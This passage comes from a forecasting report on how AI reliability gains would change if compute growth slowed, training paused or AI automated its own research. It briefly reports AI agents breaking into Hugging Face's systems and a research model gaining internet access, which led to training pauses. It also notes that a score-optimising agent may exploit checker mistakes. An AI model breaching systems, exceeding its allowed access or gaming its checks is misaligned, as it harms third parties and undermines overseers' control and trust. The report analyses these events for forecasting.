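| 3x a year | 0.24 (4.2) | 0.20 (5.0) |
| 2x a year | 0.19 (5.1) | 0.13 (7.9) |
| None | 0.12 (8.4) | 0 (never) |

If training compute grows 2x a year and algorithmic progress slows in proportion, algorithms improve 1.6x a year, so effective compute grows 3.2x a year instead of 15x. If algorithms keep improving 3x a year, effective compute grows 6x a year.

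Neither the 43% nor the 66% depends on α, and only the 66% depends on the initial rate of algorithmic progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2x to 6x a year for gains in algorithmic efficiency. If those gains continued regardless of compute, slowing compute growth from 5x to 2x a year would leave 60% to 73% of the previous pace.

Including researchers gives a result between the two columns. With the appendix's weights and staff growing 1.6x a year, slowing compute growth to 2x a year roughly halves the pace, to just under seven years per nine.

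Developers could also keep their training runs growing quickly by giving experiments a smaller share of compute. Suppose a developer has 100 units of R&D compute and uses 10 for final training runs and 90 for experiments. If its total doubles each year, to 200 and then 400 units, training can still grow fivefold each year, to 50 and then 250 units, with 150 units left for experiments in both years.

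The developer would gain at least 0.21 nines in the first year and 0.17 in the second, compared with 0.13 a year if training and experiments both grew 2x. But experiments would stop growing in the second year, which would slow later algorithmic progress. In the third year, another fivefold increase in training compute would require 1,250 units, more than the developer's total of 800. Shifting compute to training can therefore hide a slowdown in total compute growth for a couple of years, after which growth in training compute has to drop sharply.

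### Algorithms that need scale

Even if researchers kept inventing at the same rate, their inventions might be worth less without more compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that some past improvements gave much larger gains at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate what this could mean with a deliberately extreme model:

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. If algorithms are ahead of compute, capability equals T², and better algorithms add nothing until compute catches up.

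In this model, capability grows 25x a year when algorithms and compute both grow 5x. If compute growth falls to 2x, capability soon grows only 4x a year, however fast algorithms improve. On a logarithmic scale, that is again 43% of the old pace, but for a different reason, and adding research staff would not reduce the slowdown.

Ho and colleagues describe a milder possibility, in which new algorithms increase the return to each additional unit of compute. A developer whose compute barely grows would still benefit from these algorithms, but less than a developer whose compute grows quickly.

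Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a reason a slowdown could be less severe. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected more compute and looked for methods that would use it. If compute became scarce, they would have more reason to look for improvements that help at a fixed scale. Historical data can't show how many such improvements remain to be found, because developers have rarely had to rely on them.

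### Why later nines are delayed more

Suppose a system reaches one nine in January 2027 and improves at the central pace until January 2030, when compute growth falls from 5x to 2x a year. By then it has 1.88 nines. The table shows when it would reach each further nine, with the delay in years in brackets.

| Nine | No slowdown | Algorithms stay at 3x | Algorithms slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
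| Second (99%) | May 2030 | August 2030 (0.2) | December 2030 (0.5) |
| Third (99.9%) | October 2033 | September 2035 (1.9) | October 2038 (5.0) |
| Fourth (99.99%) | March 2037 | November 2040 (3.7) | September 2046 (9.5) |

The second nine is only slightly late because the system had nearly reached it before the slowdown. After that, each nine takes 7.9 years instead of 3.4 in the proportional case, so every further nine adds 4.5 years to the delay.

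A simple formula gives the delay for any milestone. If the pace falls to a fraction f of its old value, then

delay = time that was left on the old schedule × (1/f − 1)

For f = 0.43, the multiplier is 1.32. In January 2030, the third nine was 3.8 years away on the old schedule, so it arrives 3.8 × 1.32 = 5 years late. If money ran short and the slowdown began in January 2028 instead, each of the three nines in the table would be delayed by a further 2.6 years.

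The lag in algorithmic progress would shorten these delays a little. With p = 1, algorithms improve faster than their new steady rate for a year or two after the slowdown, which adds about 0.06 of a nine in total. At the slower pace, that gain would otherwise take half a year, and nearly all of it comes by the third nine. The third nine would therefore come about four and a half years late instead of five.

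For the same reason, users who need higher success rates wait longer. Given the gap measured for Claude Opus 4.5, going from 50% to 80% success takes two years at the long-run doubling time of seven months. If the doubling time rose to 16 months, as it would in the proportional case, the wait would be 4.6 years. A slowdown in 2030 might barely affect a company that can use an agent with one failure in a hundred, but it would add years to the plans of one that needs fewer than one in a thousand.

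### Pauses and slower growth

After a pause, progress resumes at the old rate. If all research, training and construction stopped for one year from January 2030, the second, third and fourth nines would each arrive a year late. On a graph of nines against time, a pause shifts the rest of the line to the right, while slower growth makes the line less steep. The slowdown in the table would delay the second nine by less than a year's pause would, but it would delay the fourth nine by nearly ten times as long as the pause.

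A temporary slowdown eventually has the same effect as a pause. In the proportional case, if compute grew 2x a year for five years and then returned to 5x a year, all later nines would be delayed by about 2.8 years.

The training pauses of 2026 were far too short to noticeably change a forecast of nines. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. The announcement came after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

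OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026), 11 days after the pause began (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Even if all progress had stopped, the loss at the central pace would be 0.009 of a nine for 11 days and 0.011 for two weeks.

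New safety requirements can delay progress by more than the pause that introduces them. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers. If all training and experiments carried the same overhead, the direct loss would be 0.02 of a nine, or about 25 days of progress. As long as the overhead doesn't keep rising, this loss happens once and doesn't change the number of nines gained per year.

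A pause in training may not produce a lasting delay, because new chips keep arriving. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an international pause during which compute continues to double every six months. When development resumes, developers have more compute at each level of capability than they would have had without the pause. In the paper's example, a rival that ignores the pause needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months two years into it.

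If training runs stopped for a year while construction and research continued, the first run afterwards could be as large as the old trend implied, and reliability would return to its own earlier trend. If research on algorithms stopped too, reliability would be 0.12 of a nine below that trend, which is five months of progress at the central pace. Progress would be delayed by a full year only if construction stopped as well.

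Dario Amodei's 2026 call to pace frontier development, which Gan discusses, could therefore have different effects depending on what developers agreed to limit. A fixed delay before each release would shift the dates once, while a lasting cap on the yearly growth of compute would delay each nine by more than the last. Even if compute were frozen completely, algorithms that kept improving 3x a year would still add a nine every 8.4 years. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that continued algorithmic progress would probably make limits on compute unworkable at some point.

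### How far to trust the proportional result

Any two quantities that grow at constant rates will look proportional, whether or not one causes the other. Staff and spending grew quickly in the same years as horizons and compute. The history would look much the same if researchers had produced most of the algorithmic progress and compute for experiments had mattered little. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their Llama and Qwen results can't distinguish their model from others in which γ is constant.

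To identify the cause, researchers would need cases where compute and staff grew at different rates. According to Cunningham and colleagues, an earlier study used changes in the relative price of labour and compute to estimate how well each can replace the other in AI research, but its findings were inconclusive. The question matters well beyond this model, because Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls a shortage of compute the best objection to the idea that automated research could keep accelerating without more hardware.

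Slower compute growth would probably still slow algorithmic progress somewhat. Epoch AI argues that developers with less compute than they had planned would have to run fewer or smaller experiments. Small experiments are a poor substitute for large ones if the most valuable improvements work only at large scale.

The faster growth of horizons after 2024 is harder to reconcile with the model. If horizons grow in proportion to R&D compute, cutting the doubling time from seven months to four would require OpenAI's compute growth to rise from about 3.3x to 8x a year, but press figures for its spending suggest growth of about 2.4x in 2025. Something other than total R&D compute must have changed, perhaps the share used for reinforcement learning. The proportional result does not account for changes in how developers use their compute.

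Whitfill and colleagues don't consider evidence from two model families decisive, and they note that the relationship might not hold after 2025. To convert OpenAI's spending into operations, they had to guess which chips the company used, what it paid for them and how busy it kept them. They estimate algorithmic progress at 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9x to 37x. Their model also assumes that AI systems won't speed up research so much that compute for experiments no longer limits it.

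If compute growth falls from 5x to 2x, a reasonable range for the new pace of nines is 43% to 66% of the old one. The top of the range assumes that a shortage of experiments doesn't slow algorithmic progress, which seems unlikely. The bottom assumes that researchers make up none of the loss. A forecaster who wants a single number could use half, which is close to the result with researchers included. At half the pace, in the example of a slowdown in January 2030, the third nine would arrive 3.8 years late and the fourth 7.2 years late.

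## Whether automated research could keep the pace up

Automated research could speed up algorithmic progress just as compute growth slows. In the central projection, training compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x, so effective compute grows 15x. If compute growth falls to 2x, algorithms have to improve 7.5x a year to keep reliability rising by 0.29 nines a year.

| Growth of training compute | Algorithmic progress needed for 15x | Pace compared with 3x a year |
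|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | 3x a year | same |
| 3x a year | 5x a year | 1.46 times as fast |
| 2x a year | 7.5x a year | 1.83 times as fast |
| None | 15x a year | 2.46 times as fast |

The last column compares growth rates on a logarithmic scale, so 7.5x counts as 1.83 times as fast as 3x. If slower compute growth also held back research, algorithms would improve only 1.6x a year without automation, and AI would have to make progress 4.3 times as fast.

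Offsetting a slowdown takes much less acceleration than the "software intelligence explosion" that most of the literature is about, in which better algorithms make progress faster and faster without extra hardware. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, defines such an explosion as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year. At α = 0.25, that would add 1.25 nines, or more than four years of progress at the central pace.

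### The feedback loop

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop. As AI systems get better at research, they add to the research workforce. That workforce finds better algorithms, which make AI systems more capable or cheaper to run, and this expands the workforce again. This can happen quickly because a developer can start using an improved model almost at once, while better chips take years to reach a data centre. If better algorithms lower error rates as extra training compute does, AI systems keep gaining nines of reliability even when compute grows slowly.

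The argument could fail if AI writes code well but chooses experiments badly, if a larger workforce has too little compute to test its ideas, or if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Cunningham and colleagues show that diminishing returns or a shortage of one input could stop the loop of AI improving AI even after full automation. An intelligence explosion is therefore not certain, contrary to the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring one.

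### Labour without more compute

Davidson and his critics use the same formula for how research speed depends on labour and compute. Economists call it a CES production function:

pace of progress = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is compute for experiments, L is research labour (human or AI), and a is the weight on compute. ρ sets how well compute and labour can replace each other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes. When ρ is below zero, they are complements, and the pace has a limit that more labour cannot raise.

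In the table, K, L and the pace all start at 1, the weights are equal, and only labour increases. The last column gives the labour needed to go from 3x to 7.5x a year.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour | Labour needed for 1.83 times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 500 | no ceiling | 2.7 times |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling | 3.4 times |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 | 3.7 times |
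| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 4.1 times |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 11 times |

Researchers at Epoch AI pointed to an estimate of −0.4 for American manufacturing, which would stop an explosion early. Davidson thinks the value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. In manufacturing studies, the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two, whereas in an explosion it would change by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the number of workers, so they can't show the effect of workers becoming cleverer or thinking faster. Davidson finds it implausible that an unlimited supply of the best possible researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold.

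His best argument is that research depends on how many experiments can be run, not on the amount of compute itself. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Critics reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs are informative. But those runs have grown faster than the world's supply of compute, so developers have been able to run fewer and fewer experiments near that size, and algorithmic progress still did not slow down over the past decade.

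Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* supports the critics, finding that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to discover and validate. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Based on the limited data available, they think an explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. That condition is less of a problem here, since a slowdown in compute would also slow the growth of those runs.

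Nobody has measured ρ well for AI research. The main attempt, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), was inconclusive, and modellers often assume a value instead. Gan, for example, assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress. Davidson himself puts the probability of a software intelligence explosion at only 10 to 40%.

The disagreement matters less for forecasting nines than for forecasting an explosion. A pace of 1.83 is possible in every row of the table, and where ρ is −0.4 or higher, it takes at most about four times the labour, but sustaining that pace is harder than reaching it.

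### Returns to research

A single increase in the workforce speeds up progress only for a while, because ideas get harder to find. In the long run, algorithms improve at r times the growth rate of research effort, where r is the return to research (p/q in Whitfill and colleagues' model of compute slowdowns). With r = 1, algorithms improve 7.5x a year only if research effort also grows 7.5x a year. If research effort depended only on the number of AI researchers, and better algorithms let the same chips run more of them, any r above 1 would make progress accelerate by itself.

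In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, measuring research effort by the number of published papers. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty extends below 1. The measure is also crude, because papers on vision don't count as effort on language, even though language models use residual connections, an idea that came largely from computer vision.

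They also estimated r from OpenAI's inputs between 2022 and 2025. Each year, compute grew about 3.7x, staff grew 2.3x, and algorithms improved roughly 3x. With a weight of two thirds on compute, research effort grew 3.2x a year, which makes r about 0.95. This calculation leaves out academic research, which OpenAI also draws on. Academic inputs probably grew more slowly, so the true r may be higher.

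Even the higher estimates of r don't imply an explosion if experiments need compute and AI labour can grow but compute can't. In that case, Ho and Whitfill divide r by three because labour has a weight of one third, and all their estimates fall below 1.

A slowdown is a milder case, since compute would still double every year. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to compute and to algorithmic efficiency. With the same weights, the formula becomes

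growth rate of algorithms = r × growth rate of compute / (1 − r/3)

The table applies it to compute that grows 2x a year, with α = 0.25.

| Return to research, r | Algorithmic progress per year | Growth of effective compute | Nines per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (OpenAI) | 2.6x | 5.2x | 0.18 |
| 1.2 (lowest central estimate from papers) | 4.0x | 8.0x | 0.23 |
| 1.5 | 8.0x | 16x | 0.30 |
| 1.9 (highest central estimate from papers) | 36x | 73x | 0.47 |

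Full automation would therefore maintain the central pace only if r is about 1.5 or more. With OpenAI's r of 0.95, the pace would be roughly the same as if algorithms kept improving 3x a year regardless of compute.

Progress would also get a one-off boost when AI took over the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that one frontier developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies employ thousands. A thousandfold increase in labour would raise research effort tenfold. With r = 0.95, algorithms would eventually gain an extra factor of about 25, which would add 0.35 of a nine. That would cover the shortfall from the central pace for about three years. The real gain would be smaller, because running millions of AI researchers would take chips away from experiments.

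These formulas count researchers but barely account for how good they are. Ho and Whitfill note that infinite copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little impact. Their model also has no limit on parallel work, so in it enough researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes. They conclude that existing data can't settle the question and propose experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. Another experiment would test whether algorithms found in small training runs still help in large ones, though at frontier scale it would cost as much as a frontier run.

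*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models the difference between having more AI researchers and having better ones. Greater efficiency produces more AI research from each chip, while greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks are complements, so with a fixed number of people, extra AI copies eventually add little unless capability improves too. The model leaves out compute for experiments, which makes it optimistic about whether automated research could keep the pace up.

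### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much AI would have to help research before progress could accelerate without growth in staff or compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. The condition is

r × (research effort gained per index point) × (index points gained from better algorithms) > 1

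They take r as 1 and the last factor as 6.5, so each index point has to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, well below the threshold. But the gain per point is probably rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

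Adding nines on schedule requires a weaker loop than that. Effective compute growth of 15x a year raises the index by 6.5 × ln(15) = 17.6 points. If compute growth falls to 2x a year, algorithmic progress has to reach 7.5x to keep effective compute growing at 15x. If the other research inputs slow along with compute, together they support only 1.6x, so AI has to multiply research effort by a further 4.7 each year. That is a gain of about 9% for each of the 17.6 points, almost exactly what Anthropic's staff reported.

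That match is encouraging only if the fourfold figure is right, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. The figure also covers only people's output, and research needs compute too. If labour has a weight of one third in research effort, quadrupling labour multiplies research effort by 1.6, or 3% per point. Algorithms would then improve 2.1x a year and reliability would rise by 0.16 nines a year, about half the central pace.

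Two members of the team call their calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026). They say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because none of the evidence for bottlenecks is overwhelming.

### Research taste

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, separates coding from research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Taste matters when compute is scarce because it makes each experiment more valuable, whereas faster coding only gets experiments ready sooner. In the model, AI first takes over coding, at a date that depends heavily on METR's time horizons. It then matches the best human researcher's taste, after which people no longer contribute to research.

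The model mainly tests whether better taste alone could make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. With median settings, each doubling instead takes 20% longer than the one before, so the sixth would take 2.5 times as long as the first. The doublings do get faster in 38% of simulations, but many of the settings are intuitive guesses, so that figure mostly reflects the forecasters' uncertainty.

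An earlier version predicted full automation of coding three to five years sooner. About two years of the change came from expecting AI to help less before that point. The old version implicitly assumed that if AI made research twice as fast, algorithms would improve twice as fast forever. It also ignored the compute that experiments need, and correcting this added about another year.

### Evidence from inside the developers

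AI does a growing share of the work. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of research and development that AI carried out with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

These are the company's own ratings, and the share of work AI does is different from a gain in speed. If the 26% means that people do 26% less of a fixed amount of work, the same staff can finish it at most 1.35 times as fast. To reach 1.83 times, AI would have to take over 45% of the work. The 1.35 estimate is too high if AI does many jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, and too low if AI also speeds up the other 74%.

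Spending on agents has risen even faster. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents went from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steepest rise began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI evidently finds the agents worth paying for, but spending is an input to research, so it doesn't measure how much faster algorithms are improving.

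Technical workers in a METR survey reported productivity gains of 1.4x to 2x, compared with the 4x at Anthropic. Self-reports may be too high, because an earlier METR experiment found that people overestimated how much AI was helping them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research judgement, in which Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025.

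A more direct test uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants' 82 improvements have made training 33 times as fast. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, METR estimates that people need about 16 hours of work for each further 1% improvement. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a highly optimised version, and their contributions so far have been small.

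*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly clears the low branches, and then progress depends on people again until someone builds a taller robot. A developer that starts using agents could therefore see a burst of improvement and mistake it for a lasting change in pace.

METR's study of Anthropic is the strongest evidence of a real speed-up. METR guesses that AI caused 80% of the 1.9-fold acceleration, which would mean AI added 72% to the old pace. That is more than the 57% that would be lost if compute growth fell to 2x and algorithmic progress slowed in proportion. But METR made that guess while compute was still growing quickly. If automated researchers depend on a growing supply of experiments, a slowdown in compute growth would also reduce the contribution needed to offset it.

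### Rare failures are expensive to measure

Automated research should work best where a program needs few resources to check whether a change helped. For example, Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains in making models run faster than in designing new architectures, which take many resources to test. Testing whether a change reduces rare failures also takes many resources, and more with every nine.

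Suppose a new training method cuts errors by a fifth. To distinguish this from luck (at two standard errors), a developer has to test the old and new models on roughly 180/ε tasks each, where ε is the error rate.

| Error rate | Tasks per model |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,800 |
| 1% | 18,000 |
| 0.1% | 180,000 |
| 0.01% | 1.8 million |

Extra researchers don't reduce the number of tasks in this calculation, and running those tasks takes compute. In the production function, labour and compute become stronger complements as reliability improves, so automation helps less with the fourth nine than with the second. The checker also has to be more reliable than the model, because the checker's mistakes limit how many nines can be measured, just as a faulty answer key does. An agent that optimises its score may learn to exploit those mistakes.

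Researchers can avoid some of this work by finding situations where the model often fails and measuring progress there, as engineers do when they test a part under extreme stress. They can also measure loss, which is calculated from every token and so needs far fewer examples. Both methods work only if improvement on these measures also means fewer of the rare failures in ordinary use, and the relation between loss and task errors already differs from one benchmark to another.

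The gains may also be uneven across kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Automated research needs only the narrow ones, so it could accelerate while reliability improved slowly at work that is harder to check, such as handling a customer's complaint. They note that narrow progress could still spill over if, for instance, automated research found a way for models to learn from far fewer examples. Without such a discovery, automation is more likely to keep reliability improving at the projected pace in programming and mathematics than in jobs where mistakes are discovered weeks later.
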